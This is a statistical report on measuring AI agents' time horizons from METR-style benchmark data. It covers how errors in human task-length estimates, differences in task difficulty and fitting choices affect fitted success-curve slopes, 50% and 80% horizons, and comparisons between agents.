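An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 1 completes 80% of tasks that really take an hour. If half of the tasks recorded as one hour really take 21 minutes and the other half 2 hours 51 minutes, the agent completes 92% of the short ones and 58% of the long ones, or 75% overall. It loses more on the long ones than it gains on the short ones because success can't go above 100%. For tasks recorded as 16 hours, the same errors raise the success rate from 20% to 25%. At four hours, the gains and losses cancel. A curve fitted to the recorded lengths is therefore too low below four hours and too high above it.

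Real errors vary continuously. Let σ be the standard deviation, in natural-log units, of the gap between a task's recorded length and the length that matches its real difficulty. A logistic curve with slope β is close to the cumulative curve of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.7/β. Independent normal variation adds its variance to this, so (1.7/β_observed)² = (1.7/β)² + σ². Solving for the observed slope gives

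β_observed ≈ β / √(1 + 0.35 β²σ²)

With β = 1 and σ = 1.05, the observed slope is about 0.85. The 50% horizon stays at four hours, but the 80% horizon drops from 60 to 47 minutes.

Noisy task lengths and unequal difficulty flatten steep curves more than shallow ones. With the same σ, a slope of 2 appears as 1.25 and a slope of 0.6 as 0.56, so two agents with these slopes look more alike than they are. However steep the true curve is, the observed slope can't exceed 1.7/σ, which is 1.6 here.

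### How far off the human times are

In a March 2026 note for METR, Barry used tasks that several people completed to estimate the error in task lengths. Barry assumed that each person's time equals the true length multiplied by a random factor, with the same spread for every task. On that model, 80% of single attempts take between about a third of the true length and three times the true length. For expert estimates, Barry used tasks whose lengths METR had estimated before it had successful human attempts. On those tasks, 80% of the estimates were between about a quarter of the measured length and four times the measured length. The standard deviations are 0.78 for a single attempt and 1.05 for an expert's estimate, so the worked example above applies the error of an expert's estimate to every task.

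Taking the geometric mean of n attempts reduces the error to 0.78/√n. With two attempts the error is 0.55, which would flatten a slope of 1 only to 0.95. This rarely helps with long tasks, because most of their lengths are expert estimates. Cotra, who works at METR, cites these estimates as one reason recent horizons are so noisy. Their errors may also be larger than Barry's figure, because Barry could check estimates only for tasks that somebody had finished.

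Systematic error has a different effect from the random error discussed so far. If every recorded length is twice the true one, the horizon doubles and the slope stays the same. METR thinks its recorded times probably overstate how long a human expert needs, which would be a reason to distrust the horizon but not the slope.

### Classical and Berkson error

Zhao applies the statistical distinction between two kinds of random error, classical and Berkson, to human times. With classical error, the recorded length is the true length times a random factor independent of the true length. Timing one person who happens to be slow produces this kind of error. With Berkson error, the true length is the recorded length times a random factor independent of the recorded length. This happens if an expert sorts tasks into one-hour, four-hour and one-day groups, and the true lengths in each group scatter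 evenly around the label.

The formula above covers Berkson error. Classical error does the same damage, and more, because it also spreads out the recorded task lengths. An extremely long recorded time is probably partly due to error, so the tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be shorter than recorded, and those with the shortest tend to be longer.

The next table compares the two for the agent with a four-hour horizon. It assumes that the suite's true task lengths are spread around 30 minutes, with 95% between 36 seconds and 25 hours, and that every task's length is measured with the error of an expert's estimate.

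| Error in the task lengths | Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 4 hours | 60 minutes |
| Berkson | 0.85 | 4 hours | 47 minutes |
| Classical | 0.69 | 7 hours 6 minutes | 57 minutes |

Classical error in task lengths pushes each agent's estimated horizon away from the middle of the suite's task lengths, making strong agents' horizons look too long and weak agents' too short. For example, a weak agent's true horizon of 8 minutes would be estimated at less than 6 minutes.

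Hilton attributed fitted slopes below 1 to errors in the task lengths, and errors of this size could explain most of those slopes. But for such errors to lower a slope from 1 to 0.71, the lowest fitted value, nearly every task would need a classical error as large as an expert's.

The errors in METR's timed attempts are probably mostly classical. Those in expert estimates could be classical or Berkson. METR could find out which by looking at the tasks that have both an estimate and measured times. If tasks that experts put at eight hours take people eight hours on average, and tasks put at ten minutes take ten minutes, the error is Berkson. If the eight-hour tasks average five hours and the ten-minute tasks average fifteen minutes, the error is at least partly classical.

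Classical error flattens the curve most when true lengths differ little, because error then makes up more of the recorded variation. It is therefore an obvious possible explanation for the very flat curve that *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found for office work. In that study, experienced workers rated more than 60,000 answers from 41 language models to text-based tasks drawn from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. The workers also reported how long each task takes people, and most of the times they gave were between one and ten hours. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log odds of an acceptable answer by 0.27, a slope of only 0.12 per natural-log unit.

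If the true slope were 1, classical error would have to make up almost nine tenths of the variance in the reported lengths to flatten it this much. Error may well explain some of the flatness, but it is unlikely to explain nearly all of it. Pooling weak and strong models also flattens a curve, because it mixes different abilities just as a suite mixes tasks of different difficulty. But pooling doesn't explain this result, because the slope became even flatter when Mertens and colleagues allowed for differences between models, workers and occupations.

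### Adding noise in order to subtract it

Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) estimates the effect of errors in METR's task lengths, which can't be removed directly, by adding more error, measuring how the results change, and extrapolating back to zero error. Barry left the single-step tasks unchanged and multiplied every other task length by a random factor, with a spread based on the estimated error for that task. Barry made 200 such data sets at each of several noise levels and refitted the curve to all of them. The extrapolation assumes that each added amount of noise equal to that already in the data multiplies the horizon by the same factor, so removing the original noise should divide the horizon by that factor.

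For Claude Opus 4.6 and the standard logistic curve, the factor is about 1.56, which cuts the horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Barry's METR note gives these results for the full TH1.1 suite:

| Curve | Corrected 50% horizon | Change | Corrected 80% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 76 min | +9% |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 7 h 4 min | −37% | 85 min | +11% |
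| Logistic with a shared slope | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 90 min | −6% |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 74 min | +9% |
| Local regression | no estimate | – | 83 min | +23% |

The corrected 50% horizons are much closer together than the uncorrected ones, which range from about 8 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours. The shared-slope estimate was the lowest before correction, and the correction hardly changes it. With the slope tied to other agents, the horizon depends mainly on how many tasks the agent completed, and errors in the task lengths don't change that number. This is another reason to use a shared slope near the end of a suite.

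For models before Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference to the 50% horizon, as expected from classical error, since those models' horizons were nearer the middle of the suite. It consistently raised their 80% horizons. A long task recorded as a short one produces failures where the curve predicts success, and these failures lower the 80% horizon more than the opposite mistake raises it.

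Barry puts little weight on the exact numbers. The best guess is that correcting for noise would lower the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but anything from no reduction to 60% is possible. For 80% horizons, the best guess is an increase of about 20%, with a range from zero to 50%. The ranges are wide because the simulations cover only data noisier than METR's, so the estimates for noise-free data rely on extrapolation. Even within the simulations, adding one dose of noise sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Local regression gave no 50% estimate because some of the noisier fits never crossed 50%.

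SIMEX also can't be used to tell whether the errors in the data are classical or Berkson. It always adds classical noise, so a strong agent's horizon rises as noise is added, even if the original errors were all Berkson and the 50% horizon needed no correction. Zhao gives an example for a different parameter, estimated from repeated runs. When the true error is Berkson, SIMEX over-corrects that parameter by 5.5% if the error is as large as a single attempt's and by 9.9% if it is as large as an expert estimate's. Most of the long tasks that determine Opus 4.6's horizon have expert estimates, so whether to believe the 36% reduction depends largely on whether the errors in those estimates are classical or Berkson.

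Barry ran a cruder check that avoids the extrapolation, lowering every task length above eight hours to exactly eight and refitting the curves. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by only 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours. Gross overestimates of the longest task lengths therefore do not explain why those horizons are long.

### The November 2026 reanalysis of human times

METR's fit treats the recorded human time for each task as exact. ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis on the online forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026 that carries the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and to the rate at which they double.

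The confidence intervals of the horizons became 14% wider, a small increase compared with the uncertainty from having so few long tasks. Widening Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours by 14% on a logarithmic scale would give about 4.4 to 79 hours. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, presumably because most errors in the lengths shift the horizons of old and new models in the same direction.

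Accounting for failed human attempts had a much larger effect, raising horizons by 28 to 47%. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, but a task that half the people abandon probably takes a typical person longer than it took those who finished. Barry's correction instead lowers horizons. If the two corrections could simply be multiplied, Opus 4.6's horizon would be 6 to 18% below METR's figure. An evaluator who applied only one of them could therefore easily make the estimate worse.

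Another possible bias is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make the recorded lengths of those tasks too short compared with the rest. Recent agents would then have longer horizons than METR reports, older agents' horizons would hardly change, and the true doubling time would be shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

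### Moss's typical and marginal horizons

Even with perfect timings, the success curve would be flatter than it would be for tasks of known difficulty. In February 2026, Jonas Moss argued on this basis in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long.

Moss fitted an item-response model, as Nguyen and Fithian later did, and found large random variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an agent as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor is about 23.

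Success at a given length can then mean two things. Typical success is the agent's chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, and marginal success is its average chance over all tasks of that length. The 50% horizon is the same for both, but the 80% horizon is shorter for marginal success, for the same reason that the flattened curve in the first example was too low on the left. Moss considered the marginal horizon the useful one, since people rarely know that their task is of average difficulty. He took METR's figures to be typical horizons.

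METR reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss's model gave 21 minutes for the typical horizon and 48 seconds for the marginal one. Such a gap would affect what people should delegate today much more than it would affect forecasts, because at the 4.3-month doubling time Moss estimated, a twentyfold gap is about a year and a half of progress.

### The replies from Kwa and Barry

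Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's 2025 paper, replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. The logistic regression uses every run on every task near a given length, including the unusually hard ones, and never calculates an average difficulty for that length. Barry agreed and added that METR doesn't need a separate averaging step because the slope of a curve fitted to the raw results already reflects the variation in difficulty. A model that represents task difficulty explicitly does have to average over it afterwards.

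Moss conceded that it was wrong to call METR's horizons typical, but doubted that they were marginal either, because METR never averages over the random deviations. Kwa and Barry have the better argument here, because the success rate on a random sample of one-hour tasks estimates marginal success at one hour without a model of difficulty. The logistic formula can distort the estimate by imposing the wrong shape. But Barry's local regression, which doesn't use that formula, gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes before any noise correction, and the logistic gives 70. For that agent at least, METR's figure is not close to ten times too long.

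Kwa also compared estimates for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5. Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal 80% horizon of 5 minutes, while METR's estimate was 42 minutes. Kwa expected the true marginal horizon to lie between METR's estimate and the typical horizon, and was unsure why Moss's marginal estimate was so low. Moss pointed to the scatter in task difficulty.

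That scatter can't account for a 22-fold gap if it follows the normal distribution with the spread that Moss reports. If an agent always succeeded below some difficulty and always failed above it, its typical 80% horizon would equal its 50% horizon, and its marginal 80% horizon would be 3.7 times shorter. The ratio of typical to marginal horizon is smaller when success falls more gradually with difficulty. Moss's model also lets tasks differ in how sharply success depends on ability, which may explain some of the rest of the gap.

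Timing error also causes part of the scatter. Barry pointed out that because Moss used a single σ for all tasks, it includes both errors in expert estimates and real differences in difficulty. Barry had also built a Bayesian model, which estimates the noise separately for timed and untimed tasks and defines horizons by timed tasks only. It also calculates marginal horizons, but its 80% horizons for the best recent models were about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that the choice of tasks explains some of this difference, since the Bayesian model's 50% horizons were often longer as well. Most of the differences were within the uncertainty.

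Two models of the same general kind, both estimating marginal success, moved METR's 80% horizons in opposite directions, one by a factor of about ten and the other by a factor of two. They differ mainly in how much of the scatter they attribute to differences between tasks and how much to errors in the recorded human times. Moss would have preferred to treat the true human times as unknowns, but the public data include only one figure per task. Moss expected any such model to depend heavily on its prior assumptions, and thought the same was true of 80% horizons in general.

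### Which flattening to correct

An example can separate the two sources of flattening, noisy lengths and unequal difficulty. The steep agent has a 50% horizon of four hours, and its slope of 1.2 is assumed to describe tasks of average difficulty. The example also assumes that the total spread is the 4.7-fold one Moss reports and that every length is an expert's estimate with Berkson error. Subtracting the variance of the estimates leaves a real difficulty spread of about 3.1-fold.

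| Curve | Slope | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of average difficulty, exact lengths (typical) | 1.20 | 76 minutes |
| Random tasks, exact lengths (marginal) | 0.93 | 54 minutes |
| Random tasks, estimated lengths (what the evaluator measures) | 0.81 | 43 minutes |

The order matches Kwa's. Correcting for timing error lengthens the 80% horizon from the measured value to the marginal one, and also correcting for the spread in difficulty lengthens it to the typical one.

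The middle row is the right one for forecasting success on a randomly drawn task that takes people an hour. The evaluator should correct for timing error, because it comes from the measurement and not from the agent or the task. The evaluator should keep the spread in difficulty, because a random one-hour task may be a hard one, and the typical curve would make the agent look more reliable than it will be.

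Often the person delegating a task can only guess how long it takes. If that guess is about as good as the evaluator's estimates, and the tasks have a similar mix of lengths, the uncorrected curve in the bottom row gives the better forecast, since it already allows for wrong guesses. If the evaluator instead timed several people on each task, even the uncorrected curve is too steep for someone working from a guess.

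The typical slope can be used to apply results from one set of tasks to another. METR's tasks vary in difficulty partly because METR chose varied tasks. A company whose tasks are more alike, with a difficulty spread of 0.5 in log units, could start from the typical slope of 1.2 and average over its own spread. The slope would then be 1.13 and the 80% horizon 70 minutes, compared with 54 minutes for METR's mix. Researchers who use the slope to infer how agents fail during a task also have to allow for the spread, because unequal difficulty can affect the slope in the same way as a change in the risk of failure.

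Separating errors in recorded task length from real differences in difficulty takes more human timings, not more agent runs. A hard one-hour task and a five-hour task wrongly recorded as one hour look the same in the agent's results, because the agent repeatedly fails both. For most of METR's longest tasks, even one successful timing would be an improvement. By Barry's figures, four timings would reduce the error from 1.05 to 0.39. If the error is Berkson, an error of 0.39 would flatten a slope of 1 by less than 3%.

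## Judging whether two agents' slopes differ

Two agents' fitted slopes never match exactly. The slopes quoted in *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a LessWrong post, convert to 0.84 per natural-log unit for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 0.58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. If both agents had a four-hour horizon, these slopes would imply 80% horizons of 46 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 22 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. But each slope comes from fewer than 200 tasks, and a different set of tasks would have given different slopes. An evaluator needs an interval for the difference between the slopes before concluding that the agents' true slopes differ.

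### Resampling families, tasks and runs

METR's bootstrap also gives an interval for the slope β. Before each refit, METR resamples families, tasks and runs with replacement, so some families appear twice and others not at all, and then recomputes the family weights. Each refit produces a new slope as well as a new horizon, and the interval is the middle 95% of those slopes.

Resampling families and tasks simulates how the results might have varied if METR had written a different suite. Resampling only the runs would give far too narrow an interval, because an agent that solved a task in every run will also solve it in every resample.

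METR does this resampling separately for each agent, as Barry explains in the March 2026 METR note. To compare two agents, the evaluator should instead use the same draw of families and tasks for both, refit both curves and record the difference in β. If the suite contains unusually hard short tasks, they flatten both curves, and much of the effect cancels in the difference. The runs within each task still need separate draws, because one agent's luck on a run is independent of the other's.

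Overlapping confidence intervals don't settle whether two agents' slopes differ, because the separate intervals don't account for correlation between the errors. Suppose the slopes are 0.6 and 0.9, each with a standard error of 0.12, so the 95% intervals are 0.36 to 0.84 and 0.66 to 1.14. If the errors are independent, the difference of 0.3 has a standard error of 0.17 and an interval from −0.03 to 0.63, which just includes zero, so the slopes could be equal. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 because the agents attempted the same tasks, the standard error of the difference drops to 0.12 and the interval is 0.06 to 0.54, which excludes zero.

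*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum critique, objects that METR's intervals are too wide to distinguish models whose abilities obviously differ. The objection is partly about having too few tasks, but it also comes from using one-agent intervals to compare two agents. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says the error bars for comparisons between models are only "a bit smaller", so the correlation may be well below 0.5. It is probably lowest between a weak agent and a strong one, because their slopes depend on different tasks.

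### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian fit updates a prior with the data to give a posterior, and a 95% interval for β contains 95% of the posterior probability. Kuss, Jäkel and Wichmann (2005), in *Bayesian inference for psychometric functions*, compared such intervals with bootstrap intervals on simulated observers, using 90 to 900 trials and lapse rates of 5% or 15%. The nominal 90% bootstrap intervals for the threshold contained the true value only 71 to 86% of the time, while the Bayesian intervals contained it 90 to 93% of the time. For the width of the curve, which is inversely related to the slope, the bootstrap intervals contained the true value 86 to 91% of the time. The Bayesian intervals for the width contained it 92 to 98% of the time and were typically narrower.

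These simulations don't show that METR's bootstrap intervals are too narrow. Kuss and colleagues' bootstrap generated new data from the fitted curve and treated every trial as independent, whereas METR resamples its actual tasks. Sensible priors, including one for the lapse rate, also helped their Bayesian fits.

In their program psignifit 4, Schütt and colleagues replaced the assumption of independent trials with a beta-binomial model, in which each block of trials has a success rate drawn at random around the curve. A parameter η, between 0 and 1, sets how widely the blocks scatter. With N trials per block, the variance of the observed success rate is 1 + (N − 1)η² times what it would be if the trials were independent. This factor is the design effect used to plan repeated runs, with η² in place of ρ, so an evaluator can treat each task as a block and the agent's runs at it as the trials.

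Agents scatter far more than the observers for whom Schütt and colleagues chose their default settings. In 489 real data sets from vision experiments, η never exceeded 0.35. GPT-5's ρ is roughly two thirds near its horizon, which corresponds to an η of 0.82. The program's default prior puts less than 0.1% probability on η being above 0.5. Even at an η of 0.5, the 95% intervals in the simulations contained the true threshold only about 80% of the time and the true width about 85%. A flat prior on η is safer for agents. In the same simulations, it made the intervals slightly too wide for observers with an η of 0.5, which is better than making them too narrow.

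Splitting one task's runs into several blocks would make the intervals too narrow again. The beta-binomial model also has no level for task families, and fitting two agents separately doesn't account for their having attempted the same tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's item-response model addresses both problems by including a family effect and giving each task one difficulty for all agents. Their version assumes the same β for every agent, so an evaluator who wants to compare slopes would have to let β vary by agent, then take the interval from the posterior for the difference between the two agents' β values.

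### Why errors in the horizon and the slope go together

Barry's two fits for Claude Opus 4.6 show how an agent's estimated horizon depends on the slope used. The model's 50% horizon is 12 hours with its own slope of about 0.6, but 8 hours 20 minutes with the shared slope, which works out at about 0.84. The two curves cross at about three and a half hours, where both give a success rate of 68%.

The data determine the success rate best somewhere in the middle of the informative tasks. Call that length t_c and the log odds of success there L_c. The curve has to pass close to this point whatever its slope, so

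ln h ≈ ln t_c + L_c/β

For Opus 4.6, t_c is near three and a half hours and L_c is about 0.74. L_c is positive because most of the informative tasks are shorter than the horizon, so underestimating β leads to overestimating h. For a weak agent, most tasks are longer than the horizon, so L_c is negative and underestimating β leads to underestimating h. The errors in h and β are unrelated only if the tasks are balanced around the horizon, so that L_c is close to zero.

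Reporting separate intervals for h and β hides the relationship between their errors. A 12-hour horizon with a slope of 0.84 implies 74% success at three and a half hours, and fits the results less well than a 12-hour horizon with a slope of 0.6, which implies 68%. Separate intervals make the two combinations look equally plausible. Plotting the pairs of h and β from the bootstrap avoids this problem. So does reporting β with t_c and the success rate at t_c, because the errors in β and that success rate are nearly independent.

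The lapse rate adds a third correlated error. In a case study, Kuss and colleagues compared an observer's curves for two kinds of visual pattern, with 650 trials for one and 550 for the other. One curve looked steeper, but it also had the higher estimated lapse rate, so they concluded that the data could not show a difference in width.

### The regularization mistake

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fits had an error that affected every slope. The program was supposed to choose h and β to maximise the weighted log likelihood. It actually maximised

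C × (weighted log likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. The penalty is smallest when β is zero, which would mean that task length made no difference at all. The program therefore accepted a slightly worse fit in exchange for a flatter curve.

The formula for ln h explains the effects that Barry's note describes. For strong agents, whose tasks are mostly shorter than their horizons, the flattening lengthened the 50% horizon, and the correction shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%. For weak agents, the flattening shortened it. If an agent succeeds at 30% of 15-minute tasks, for example, lowering β from 1.0 to 0.9 reduces its 50% horizon from 6.4 to 5.9 minutes. The horizons of agents in between changed less. The 80% horizons were generally too short for all agents. METR has kept the penalty in its code but made it negligible by raising C to 100,000.

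Slopes calculated from horizons published before the correction will be too low, by different amounts for different agents. It is reasonable to expect an agent's slope to be near the average of the others, but there is no reason to expect it to be near zero. Barry therefore tried penalising the distance from that average, and found that predictions for held-out tasks kept improving as the penalty grew. An infinitely strong penalty gives every agent the same slope.

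### Evidence for a shared slope

A shared slope predicted held-out tasks better than separate slopes did, both in Barry's comparison and on eleven of the twelve metrics in Nguyen and Fithian's. The exception was the score for the 50% horizon with all tasks weighted equally. Both analyses use METR's TH1.1 tasks, so the second analysis confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the result would hold on other tasks.

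Published horizons also give no sign of real differences in slope among eleven OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post lists the ratio of the 50% to the 80% horizon for these models and GPT-3.5, and each ratio can be converted to a slope. The eleven slopes lie between 0.73 and 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.07, while GPT-3.5's is 1.11. Measurement error alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.10 if each slope came from 170 independent, perfectly placed tasks. The actual spread is smaller, probably because the models attempted the same tasks and so shared much of the error. The old penalty may also have drawn the slopes together.

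The ratios in the same discussion give unusual slopes for a few models from other developers: 0.71 for xAI's Grok 4, 0.65 for a version of DeepSeek's R1 and 0.59 for Claude Opus 4.5. These are the best candidates for a real difference, but they are also the extremes of a long list, where some values will be far from the average by chance. A paired bootstrap of Opus 4.5 against GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would test the difference in slopes more directly than the held-out scores, which compare predictions.

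### Are slopes approaching the human one?

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that slopes do differ, and that agents' curves have been getting steadily flatter, moving towards the human value. The post writes slopes as negative numbers per doubling of task length, so a "rising" slope in the post corresponds to a falling β in this report.

The human curve comes from METR's timed attempts, including those that failed. It has a slope of about 0.55 per natural-log unit and a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, and it implies that people have a 22% chance of succeeding at 16-hour tasks. Zhao cites a separate analysis by Hamilton that fitted Weibull curves and found a shape parameter of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. At the 50% point, these values correspond to logistic slopes of about 0.5 for people and 0.8 to 1.2 for the models, so the human curve is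 flatter in the Weibull fits too.

The post proposes a new horizon, the task length at which an agent's curve crosses the human one. Setting the two log odds equal gives

ln t = (β_A ln h_A − β_H ln h_H) / (β_A − β_H)

where A stands for the agent and H for people. GPT-5 was more reliable than METR's human testers on tasks of up to about four and a half hours, and less reliable on longer ones. Over the whole series, this crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon. When the two slopes are equal the denominator is zero, and an agent that is already ahead on short tasks stays ahead at every length.

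For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the crossing point was 440 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, the next model in the series, it was 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. According to the post, this figure shouldn't be taken literally, because calculating it involves dividing by a number close to zero, which magnifies any error. Raising the model's slope by 0.1 while keeping its horizon fixed would lower the crossing point to roughly 450 hours. An error of that size is possible, since even 228 perfectly placed tasks would give a 95% interval of about ±0.11 for the slope.

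The human slope is just as uncertain. METR has played down its human success rates because the testers had little incentive to finish long tasks. By the post's calculation, if better-motivated people succeeded at half of the 16-hour tasks, Opus 4.5's crossing point would be 36 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39 minutes.

The trend in β is not well established either. The post's author describes it as noisy, with an R² of about 0.3 among OpenAI's models. Using METR's official slopes for those models, the author ran a one-sided test for movement towards the human slope and got a p-value of about 0.04. Across all developers, the trend was not statistically significant until Opus 4.5 was added to the data. The commenter who listed the ratios saw no consistent trend in them. The author objected that they contained rounding errors and included smaller models that METR leaves out of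 its trend. Still, the eleven slopes from GPT-4 onwards are flat over time, so any decline in that list depends on GPT-3.5, for which METR had to test a substitute model.

Opus 4.5's curve may also be flat partly because the model fails some short tasks. According to the post, it was somewhat less reliable on these than its predecessors. Opus 4.6 has a similar slope even after METR's correction, and in Barry's experiment much of Opus 4.6's flatness came from failures on short tasks. If that is typical, these models' slopes are close to the human one at least partly because they fail easy tasks, not only because they do well on long ones.

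### Why good predictions don't prove the slopes equal

Fitting a separate slope for each agent gives estimates that are right on average but noisy. Sharing one slope across agents removes most of that noise but introduces an error for any agent whose true slope differs from the average. Let s be the standard error of a separately estimated slope and τ the standard deviation of the agents' true slopes. The average squared error is s² with separate slopes and about τ² with a shared one, so sharing gives better estimates whenever τ is smaller than s.

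With an average slope of 0.84 and an s of 0.15, true slopes could have a standard deviation τ of 0.12, and a shared slope would still have a lower average squared error than separate slopes. About one agent in twenty would then have a true slope below 0.6 or above 1.08. Barry's finding that results kept improving as the penalty grew suggests that τ is smaller than 0.12, but can't show that it is zero. If τ were 0.05, the average squared error would be 0.00225 with the ideal penalty, 0.0025 with a shared slope and 0.0225 with separate slopes. The difference between the first two probably wouldn't be detectable in held-out scores from 79 task families.

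A difference in fitted slopes might come from the tasks rather than the agents. Tasks, like test questions, can differ in discrimination, which is how sharply they separate stronger agents from weaker ones. Moss suggests in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that β could vary by both agent and task, though he doubts this would change much. If β does vary by task, agents whose horizons fall among highly discriminating tasks will have steeper curves for that reason alone.

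### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between separate slopes and a shared one. It pulls each agent's slope towards the average, and pulls hardest on the slopes that are least certain. The weight on the agent's own estimate is

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Opus 4.6 has a slope of 0.6 when fitted separately, and the shared slope is 0.84. If s is 0.15 and τ is 0.1, then w is 0.31 and the pooled slope is 0.77. The horizon also changes, because the curve must still give a success rate of about 68% at three and a half hours. The horizon is about 9 hours with the pooled slope, compared with 12 hours with the separate slope and 8 hours 20 minutes with the shared one. If many more tasks reduced s to 0.05, w would rise to 0.8 and the pooled slope would be 0.65.

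A hierarchical Bayesian model does this by estimating every agent's h and β together with the average slope and τ. It is a better default than one shared slope or fully separate slopes, because it approaches the first if the agents look alike and the second if they don't. Its weakness is that τ is hard to estimate from 26 agents, many of them successive versions of the same model, so the evaluator should try several priors for it. A new kind of agent may also have little in common with the earlier ones, so the evaluator should report its unpooled slope beside the pooled one.

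### Telling 0.6 from 0.9

Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference between slopes of 0.6 and 0.9 at the 5% significance level. The standard error of the difference must then be at most 0.3/2.8, or 0.107. The table assumes that both agents have a 12-hour horizon and attempt each task once, and that the tasks are unrelated.

| Conditions | Tasks per agent |
|---|---|
| Ideal task lengths, up to 650 hours | about 230 |
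| No tasks over 30 hours | about 340 |
| No tasks over 30 hours, same tasks for both agents, errors correlated at 0.5 | about 180 |
| Task lengths of the 350-run plan, lapse rate unknown | at least 1,200 |
| The same plan, same tasks for both agents, errors correlated at 0.5 | at least 650 |

The first three rows use the formula for the best possible standard error, adapted to the longest available tasks, and assume no lapses. The last two use the 20% standard error of the 350-run plan, which allows for an unknown lapse rate. With that plan's 300 tasks and separate sets for the two agents, the evaluator would have about one chance in four of detecting the difference. Giving both agents the same tasks takes no extra work and may halve the number of tasks required. Measuring the lapse rate well also helps, since much of the gap between the second and fourth rows comes from not knowing it.

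METR's 228 tasks therefore aren't enough to reliably distinguish most pairs of agents by slope, even when one agent's 80% horizon is twice the other's. Failing to find a difference is only weak evidence that the slopes are equal.

### What a report of a slope should contain

- The estimate of β, the formula of the curve, and whether the logarithm is natural or to base 2.
- An interval, with a statement of what the evaluator resampled or modelled. An interval based on runs alone is too narrow.
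- The horizon from the same fit, and either the correlation between ln h and β or the task length at which the success rate is best known.
- How the fit treats lapses, and the slope under at least one other assumed lapse rate.
- Any penalty or prior, including its strength and the value towards which it pulls. METR's mistake would have been easier to spot if every chart had carried this line.
- The number of tasks and families shorter and longer than the horizon, and the longest task. The number of runs says little by itself.
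- How many task lengths are expert estimates, and whether the slope includes a correction for errors in them.
- The separate, shared and partially pooled slopes. If they disagree, the data on that agent are too thin to settle its slope.
- For a comparison, the paired difference and its interval, not two intervals side by side.
- The result of every run, with its task and family. METR publishes its run data, and anyone with such data can calculate a paired interval that the original report left out.

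## What the slope says about how agents fail

An agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks but only 50% of four-hour tasks must have more ways to fail on the longer ones. Several researchers have used the slope to infer whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. They treat task length like time in a medical study, with each run lasting until its first fatal mistake. But this can't be inferred from the success curve alone, because a constant, a falling and a rising risk can all fit the same curve, and most benchmarks don't record the data needed to choose between them.

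### A half-life for agents

Survival analysts call this risk the hazard. It is the rate at which an agent that has not yet failed goes on to fail as it works through a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent's hazard is constant, with time counted in minutes of human work. If q is the chance of getting through one minute, the chance of getting through t minutes is q^t. At the 50% horizon h, q^h is one half, so q = 2^(−1/h) and

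p = 2^(−t/h)

The success rate halves whenever the task gets longer by h, so the horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. Taking logarithms gives the task length for any chosen success rate:

p-horizon = h × ln(1/p) / ln 2

In Ord's model, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of 77 minutes and a 99% horizon of three and a half minutes. The model has no separate slope parameter, so if it were right, an agent's 50% horizon would determine its whole success curve.

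Ord pictures a task as a series of steps that must all succeed. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work half the time can't finish a two-day task just as often, since it would succeed on both days only a quarter of the time. It would also explain why 50% and 80% horizons have grown at the same pace, because halving a constant hazard doubles both.

To test the idea, Ord overlaid exponential curves on METR's charts for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as the logistic, with one parameter instead of two. METR's horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, while the exponential predicts 0.32. The exponential fitted the human data much worse. People's 50% horizon was about an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts 0.4% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. (Ord's essay gives the prediction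 as 6.25%, an arithmetic error that understates the mismatch.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the human curve may mix people of different ability.

### Hamilton's Weibull fits

The Weibull curve, p = 2^(−(t/h)^k), becomes Ord's model when k = 1. Read as a survival curve, it has a hazard proportional to t^(k−1). If k is above 1, the hazard rises as the agent gets further into the task, as in a machine that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls. At k = 0.6, it falls by 60% each time the agent's progress increases tenfold.

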